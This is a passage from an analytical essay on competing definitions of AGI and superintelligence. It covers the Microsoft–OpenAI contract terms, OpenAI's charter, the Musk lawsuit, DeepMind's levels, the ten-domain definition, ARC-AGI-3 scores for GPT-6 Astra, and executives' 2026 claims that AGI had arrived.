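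Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models within limits on computing power. These limits are measurable because engineers can count the computation used to train a model, but the companies did not write a measurable rule for AGI itself.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining it remained the same. They did not repeat the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it was the sentence from 2019, the profit test or both.

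Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft announced that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total. The table compares the announced terms.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
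| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's programming interface only on Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |
| Confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. This is an inference, because Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. The inference is strong for the licence and the payments, which now end on calendar dates, but weaker for the research methods, which the announcement doesn't mention. Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud partner, and it no longer pays OpenAI 20% of the revenue from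 selling OpenAI's models.

If OpenAI had declared AGI and a panel had agreed, Microsoft would have received no new models under the 2019 terms. Under the October 2025 terms, it would have kept access to new models but lost its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods. Under the published April 2026 terms, it would lose nothing.

A dispute about cloud computing seems to have led to the change. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft was concerned this might violate their contract. There is no sign that the companies disagreed about whether a model was AGI. The amendment nonetheless greatly reduced the risk to Microsoft from remarks like Altman's and Brockman's. The clause was still in force when Altman said in December 2025 that AGI had gone "whooshing by", but he said it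 in passing in an interview, not as a formal declaration. By the time Brockman called GPT-6 Astra AGI in September 2026, even a formal declaration would probably not have affected Microsoft's licence or its payments.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter contains a promise that could harm the company's business far more than its licence terms with Microsoft. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

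Even with this example, OpenAI would have to decide that a rival shared its values and took safety seriously enough before acting on the promise. It would also have to agree that the rival was ahead, since the promise applies only to a project that comes close "before we do". If OpenAI expects to build AGI first, it can sincerely believe that no rival has ever met that condition. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

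The probability is even harder to establish. The rival has the best evidence about its own chances, but it may exaggerate its progress to investors and hide its methods from competitors. The outcome would not settle whether the estimate had been right either, because a rival with a 60% chance of success would still fail four times in ten.

The estimate also depends on how AGI is defined. A forecaster might give a rival a 70% chance of building a system that works at human level in many fields within two years, but only a 20% chance of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would have to stop competing under the first definition, which Altman used in 2025, but not under the second, which is the charter's. The charter's definition should presumably apply, since the promise is also in the charter.

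OpenAI did not appoint anyone outside the company to make these judgements. The Microsoft agreement did eventually include a panel, and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and the means to sue. The charter describes OpenAI's main duty as one to humanity, which cannot sue to enforce it. In practice, the charter's promise takes effect if OpenAI's leaders decide that it does. The promise could still influence them, since employees might hold them to it and breaking a public promise is embarrassing.

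It is unclear whether OpenAI still upholds its promise to assist a rival. The charter was still on its website in June 2026. But the five principles that Altman published that April do not include the promise, and Euronews (2026) wrote in a heading that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". The heading overstates the evidence, because leaving a promise out of a new document does not withdraw it. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda in June, it said that the five principles guide its work and did not mention the promise.

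Altman's new principles contain something similar. He expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further with its own work. This could mean a pause, after which everyone could resume, whereas the 2018 charter promised that OpenAI would give up the race and help someone else win it. Altman could easily honour his pledge to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles by briefly stating whether the 2018 promise still holds and, if not, why.

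### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk filed his first complaint against OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, accused the company of breaking a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI as an open, nonprofit project. He claimed that the language model GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's board had not decided whether GPT-4 was AGI, and Musk asked the court to rule that it was and that the licence did not cover it. He also asked for a ruling on Q*, a model he believed OpenAI was developing.

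His evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning, and 77% on a sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. An incomplete version of AGI is usually not AGI, so the quotation weakens his claim about as much as it supports it. The exam results show that GPT-4 knew a great deal, but they are poor evidence that it could work with high autonomy or outperform people at most paid work, which the Microsoft contract required.

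The complaint also describes AGI more loosely, as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human". It was much easier to argue that GPT-4 met that description. But Musk wanted a ruling on Microsoft's licence, and the relevant definition was the one in Microsoft's contract, which was not yet public.

Musk also had to explain why a court should decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, since he acknowledged that the decision belonged to OpenAI's board. He argued that Altman had picked the new directors after November 2023 with Microsoft's approval, and that they lacked the expertise to make an independent judgement. Text messages that emerged later support part of this argument, because they show that Microsoft objected to candidates. They do not show that the directors were unable to recognise AGI, and any bias on the board would have no bearing on whether GPT-4 was capable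 enough to qualify.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk filed a new complaint in federal court that August. In its answer and counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its mission as ensuring that "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans" benefits all humanity. This phrase omits the charter's references to autonomy and economically valuable work. It also doesn't specify what the AI must outperform humans at, so a chess program could meet the description. The phrase was background to OpenAI's argument, so its lawyers may have been summarising, although the dispute was about the company's mission.

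The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. By then it centred on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, in part by violating its mission. The Information observed that AGI was ever-present at the trial but hardly discussed directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The restriction was reasonable in a case about broken promises, but it reduced the chance that anyone would have to explain what AGI was.

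The testimony and exhibits were mostly about who would control AGI. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk in a 2017 email that his plan for the company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk worried in a 2023 text message that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". They all spoke of AGI as if it would be a single thing that somebody could own, and they could argue about who should own it without defining it.

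One exhibit is a March 2026 social media post in which Musk wrote that Tesla, his car company, "will be one of the companies to make AGI". Two years earlier, he had told a court in his complaint that AGI already existed. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since Tesla could make AGI after OpenAI had, but the post's wording is strange given his earlier claim.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to reject Musk's claims, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. They found that he had sued too late. Their finding on the time limit was only advisory, but the judge followed it, and the case ended before anyone weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI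 and lost* calls the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission or whether GPT-4 was AGI.

An appeal court could revive Musk's claims but would be unlikely to rule on the definition of AGI. The claims that went to trial concerned the use of charitable donations. Whether GPT-4 counted as AGI mattered in 2024 mainly because Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI. Under the terms announced in April 2026, the licence runs through 2032 whether or not OpenAI has built AGI.

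## AGI as the range of human thinking, and the claims that it has been reached

Musk's 2024 complaint loosely compared AGI with the human mind, whereas OpenAI's charter compares it with workers. Several groups of researchers have tried to make the comparison with the mind precise enough to measure. Their work became more important in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both said that AGI was here, referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Astra is therefore a good test case for the definitions.

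### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, prefers a scale to a single threshold. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, its researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed rating AI systems on their performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well.

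Morris and colleagues rate performance from Level 0, which is software without AI, to Level 5. An "Emerging" system at Level 1 equals an unskilled person or does slightly better. A "Competent" system at Level 2 reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at Level 3 reaches the 90th, and a Level 4 system reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system at Level 5 outperforms everybody. Level 4 was originally named "Virtuoso", but they changed this to "Exceptional" in September 2025. They also class each system as narrow, if it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They call a system that is both general and Competent a "Competent AGI", and suggest that this level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI.

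The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so the standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose that 50 adults in a town of 1,000 can translate Japanese, and a program translates better than 20 of them. It isn't Competent at translation, because it beats only 40% of the skilled adults. But it also beats the 950 people who can't translate Japanese, which puts it ahead of 97% of the town.

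A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile at "most cognitive tasks". The paper doesn't list the tasks, so its threshold is open to the same disputes about counting as the charter's. If there were 100 cognitive tasks, a system that was Competent at 51 would get the same label as one that was Competent at 99. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality.

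On this scale, Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's charter at Level 4 and Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Level 2. Someone who follows Legg could therefore announce AGI years before someone who follows the charter, and each would be right by their own definition. Level 4 seems too high for the charter, though, because a system slightly better than the typical worker at most jobs would arguably outperform humans at them without coming near the 99th percentile that Level 4 requires.

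Morris and colleagues also count what a system could do, even if no one uses it, so a capable system banned by regulators would still qualify. They judge systems by what they accomplish, not how they do it, so a system need not be conscious or think like a person. They treat autonomy separately. A system that acted only when asked could be a Competent AGI, although it would not be "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense.

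In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. They judged these systems Competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most tasks, and named mathematics as a weak point. The best systems are no longer weak at mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra is surely at least an Emerging AGI, but whether it is a Competent one is still unknown. Morris and colleagues wrote that an unambiguous rating would require a standardised set of tests, and nobody has published one that compares Astra with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks.

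Single examples are weak evidence of a model's level, because a Competent AGI may fail at a minority of tasks. In April 2026, Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Do we already have AGI?* that leading models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. By July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had beaten one. Todd's other examples, doing novel research and leading a company, are stronger evidence because so much skilled work resembles them.

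Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has set a stricter standard in interviews, defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, rather than most of them. But it is unclear whether this means the capabilities of an individual or of humanity as a whole, which include things hardly any individual can do, such as composing a great symphony.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's newest measurement framework, starts from the same idea and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, attention, memory and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. An evaluator would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions,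 then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score, so a high percentile in one faculty can't hide a low one in another.

This sample is a cross-section of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 scale used only adults skilled at each task. Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers. The change probably lowers the standard wherever a skill is rare, as the Japanese translation example suggests, although the new tests are meant to measure broad faculties rather than trades. Burnell and colleagues describe what profiles above the median and at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would mean, but they don't call either one AGI. They present only hypothetical profiles, have not rated any real system, and acknowledge that good tests of attention, learning, metacognition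 and social cognition are largely missing.

### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

In October 2025 more than 30 researchers quantified how far AI was from AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. The researchers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the industry's claims. They took the list of abilities they measured from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

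The definition has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI. The table gives typical examples of the tasks.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
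| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
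| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain's score is the sum of points for smaller abilities. For example, on-the-spot reasoning gives four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adapting. Its overall score was more than double GPT-4's, but neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories, much like a well-read person who can no longer form them.

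Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that giving every domain the same weight was a choice. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80%, GPT-5 would score about 51%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging altogether, because strong domains can compensate for a complete failure elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores. These objections matter for the score as a measure of progress, but they don't affect which systems count as AGI, because reaching 100% requires full marks in every domain, whatever the weights.

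A perfect score is a higher standard than the one-sentence definition suggests. A tone-deaf professor is a well-educated adult but would lose a point for musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, not someone with a college degree. They don't report how real people score. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks in general for this omission, which is serious here because without human scores nobody can tell how many well-educated adults would reach 100%.

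Applying the definition also takes more judgment than its percentages suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but leave evaluators to choose the best tests available and grade the answers themselves. This protects the definition from companies that train their models on a published test, but it also means that two honest graders could give the same system different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with taking its domains from an outside theory that its proponents can't revise, but adds that whoever applies it still chooses the tests, the weights and how to treat memory.

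The result for a system like Astra could depend on how evaluators treat memory. Suppose an assistant can search an archive of every past conversation. A user asks for the address she mentioned yesterday, and the assistant looks it up and answers correctly. Morris and colleagues, who count only what a system accomplishes, should accept this. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long prompts as "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They argue that such methods don't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience. If they are right, the assistant should fail on harder memory tasks, and an evaluator could test that without deciding what counts as real memory.

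Nobody seems to have published an official score for Astra. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also uses the scores from the original table. GPT-5's 57% is therefore a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. If Astra still earned nothing for memory storage, it could not score above 90%.

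### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

The definitions above are based on what a system can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks this confuses skill with intelligence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system knows at the start. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how much new situations differ from those the system has already encountered.

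For example, if two students begin with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A program that had memorised the best reply to every position would play better than both, but it would not have shown any intelligence in Chollet's sense, because its makers had supplied the skill in advance. He therefore regards high scores on familiar tasks as weak evidence of intelligence.

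In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can". The foundation says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it makes a harder test when systems catch up. The first version used visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses games.

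Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Later levels combine the rules into harder puzzles and count for more in the score. According to an appendix to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions. Keeping most games secret makes it harder for a company to train its models on them.

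*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, scores each level by dividing the number of actions people need by the number the AI takes and squaring the result. If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, an agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. An AI can therefore solve every level and still get a very low score if it takes many more actions than people do.

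ARC Prize based the human figures on about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't lower the standard. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that every person can.

This scoring method captures only part of Chollet's idea, because it counts a player's experience inside the game but not before it. A person has already had years of games and ordinary life, and a language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read. If a company had also trained its model on millions of similar games, the model might need few actions because the games were no longer very new to it. Keeping the test games secret guards against memorised answers but not against this kind of training.

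### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Early results on the new test were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness (the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back) and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for models from every company. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game and lets it write notes to itself, but the model has to decide what to record and loses any earlier reasoning it leaves out. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that they still fit. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI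 debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says that the standard test removes the model's memory after every move, which is nearly right but leaves out the notes.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. OpenAI's models have settings for how much they reason before answering. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% on the "low" setting to 62.7% on the highest. On the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even at "none".

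OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness before Astra came out. In July it reported that retaining reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled its earlier model's scores. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

The Provider Adapter, with which Astra scored 99.9%, is in one respect closer to the conditions for ARC Prize's human players than the Standard harness, on which it scored 62.7%. The human players had no notepad but could remember what they had just been thinking, whereas Astra on the Standard harness had a notepad but could not remember its reasoning. This is a reason not to dismiss the higher score as inflated. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing a whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use. They admit the awkward consequence that a model's apparent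 intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase, and OpenAI's context features can't explain it because neither model had them.

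On the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, Greg Kamradt of Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, and it acknowledges that this guess was wrong for the best models.

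Astra was less efficient when measured by cost. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the bill covers one run through the 55 games. Human players cost ARC Prize about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize counts actions because it wants to know how much experience a player needs to learn, which fits Chollet's definition, but an employer would probably care more about cost.

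ARC Prize nevertheless says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had already warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are narrow. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Someone starting a new job, by contrast, has to cope with colleagues who change their minds and with goals that nobody has stated clearly. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

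This caution is unavoidable because ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn "any" skill a human can. If people learn even one skill much faster than a system does, the system isn't AGI, but success on a finite set of games can't prove that it is. Success on ARC-AGI-3 removes one reason to deny that a system is AGI, but a company could pass test after test and always face another. ARC Prize is already considering what the next tests should measure, including open-ended innovation.

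ARC Prize's own account contains a stronger reason for saying no. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness, and Astra scored only 62.7% there. This score alone doesn't show that Astra failed to solve games, because an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about the same. But ARC Prize ran public and semi-private games at six effort settings. If it tried all 80 games at every setting, there were 480 combinations, and Astra solved only 167 of them on both harnesses. Since Astra solved almost everything on the Provider Adapter, it must have left many games unfinished on the Standard harness.

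### The claims by Huang and Brockman

Jensen Huang had already said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. His criterion then was an AI agent that builds a billion-dollar business, even if only briefly. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, had earlier proposed a similar test: giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million in a few months. Morris and colleagues liked that Suleyman's test involves a long and complicated real task, but found it too narrow and worried about rewarding profit alone. Huang's criterion has the same faults, and luck would also play a large part. An agent might qualify by launching thousands of simple apps, one of which became wildly popular for a month, without being able to do much else.

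Greg Brockman was more cautious that spring and spoke of AGI as still to come. In April he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over text models was settled and that the technology "is going to go to AGI". At the briefing for Astra's launch in September, he said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes these remarks from a report in The Verge.

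Brockman did not give a criterion. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's reply is unsatisfactory because, if AGI is a mission concept and the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, its arrival ought to change what OpenAI does, and he did not say how.

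The closest that reports of the launch come to a standard for AGI is in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, where Fried (2026) writes that executives suggested this could be the moment when AI equals human capabilities. That leaves open which humans and which capabilities they meant. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's written launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in an essay published with the release that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour". This doesn't contradict Brockman under a definition like Google DeepMind's, which disregards how a system gets its results, but it falls well short of a claim that OpenAI has matched the human mind.

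On 6 September Huang posted "AGI has arrived" in response to Astra, this time without defining AGI. He had already considered it achieved in March, so it is hard to see how it could arrive in September unless he had changed his standard. His company sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, so the claim is good for its business. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't mean he is wrong.

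Marcus replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The complaint about definitions is correct. Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence that a system deserves the "G" in AGI.

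Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of unfairly changing his standard for AGI. It argues that he helped write the ten-domain definition, then switched to a list of tasks that partly describe superintelligence. The accusation is only partly fair, because Marcus has favoured such lists for years. In 2022 he proposed five tasks, which included understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without errors. Few people could do all five, so Forrester has a point about the difficulty of such lists. But Marcus could equally have objected under the definition he co-wrote, since nobody had shown that Astra scored 100% on it. That would have been a stronger objection, because the ten-domain definition sets the standard at one well-educated adult.

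The AGI Society, a researchers' association linked to the field's annual conference, made the most systematic comparison in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026. The paper begins by observing that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, to Nilsson's employment test and the test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society believes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

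AGI Society's comparison has large gaps. For the imitation game, and for the Lovelace test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. This is reasonable if a new model can do everything its predecessors could, but the evidence doesn't come from Astra itself. The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. Combining the two models' achievements might be allowed under OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but not under a definition that requires one general system.

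### What each definition implies for Astra

OpenAI's own figures are mixed. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a workflow with many steps. These results are relevant to the paid-work definition, but they don't show whether Astra meets it, because none of them measures what share of jobs or wages Astra could account for. The AutomationBench score also seems at odds with Brockman's remark, since an employee who completed only four in ten workflows might be dismissed. That comparison is only suggestive without figures for how people do on the same tasks.

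In the table, "not measured" means nobody has published the evidence the definition requires. The Level 1 verdict is inferred from the rating of much weaker chatbots in 2023.

| Definition or claim | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Level 1 (Emerging) | Equals an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks | Chatbots reached this level in 2023 | Met |
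| Levels of AGI, Level 2 (Competent) | 50th percentile of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | No standard set of tests | Not measured |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive capabilities | Tests for several of Google DeepMind's ten faculties are missing | Not measured |
| Ten cognitive domains | 100% across the domains | No published score; GPT-5 had 57% | Not measured |
| ARC Prize's definition of AGI | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Human parity on one set of games, with OpenAI's context features | Not measured beyond those games |
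| ARC Prize's expectation of a future AGI | Solves ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness | 62.7% | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Partial results on computer and office tasks | Not measured |
| Huang, March 2026 | An agent briefly builds a billion-dollar business | No published test | Not measured |
| Brockman and Huang, September 2026 | No criterion given | None that could count for or against | No verdict possible |

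## What companies mean by superintelligence, and the terms that replace AGI

Well before Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived, several companies had stopped naming it as their goal. Hayden Field described the change in *It's the great AGI rebrand* (The Verge, 2025; reprinted by Digitpatrox as *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*). Meta was now pursuing "personal superintelligence", Microsoft "humanist superintelligence", Amazon "useful general intelligence" and Anthropic "powerful AI". Field thought the new phrases still meant essentially the same thing.

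The companies' terms differ greatly as definitions. Bostrom defines superintelligence purely by ability, as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. His definition doesn't specify what the system is for or who gets to use it. Some of the companies' terms also set a level of ability, but others describe only a purpose or a way of distributing the product, so a system could fit them without being especially intelligent.

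### OpenAI's definitions

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". It proposed an international agency for the most advanced AI projects, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Because the definition is relative to AGI, the level of ability it describes depends on how AGI is defined, which is disputed. If AGI means a system as good as a typical worker, something dramatically more capable might only equal the best specialists.

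The three founders also thought that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. That much work would not require exceptional skill, since a company could match the output of 500,000 clerks by running 500,000 copies of a program no better than one clerk. Bostrom had excluded companies from his definition because they are not intellects, however much they produce. The founders suggested that the agency decide which projects to inspect by a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power, which inspectors could track, rather than by the founders' own definition.

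That July, in a call for researchers to join its safety work, OpenAI said in a footnote that it wrote about superintelligence instead of AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". By November 2025 it was using the word without defining it. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recommends very little new regulation for AI at about its present level, but working closely with governments if superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen. A regulator would need to know which situation applied, but OpenAI gave no way to tell.

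Altman was meanwhile proposing his own tests. According to Fortune (2025), he told the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025 that AI might in a couple of years make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. But people have long used machines to discover things they could not have found alone. In 1976 two mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, using a computer program that checked far more cases than anyone could by hand but that nobody would call superintelligent.

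### A better president than any person

Altman offered a different definition that December, in the podcast interview where he said AGI had gone "whooshing by". Windows Central quotes him as regretting that "we never defined" AGI, although OpenAI's charter does define it. His "candidate definition" of superintelligence is a system that can do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory.

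This standard is higher than Bostrom's in one respect, because it compares the system with people who have AI to help them. It is lower in two others, because Altman doesn't require the system to do greatly better than those people, only better, and he names three jobs instead of virtually all domains. Those jobs draw on many abilities, though, so a system that did all of them well could hardly be a narrow specialist.

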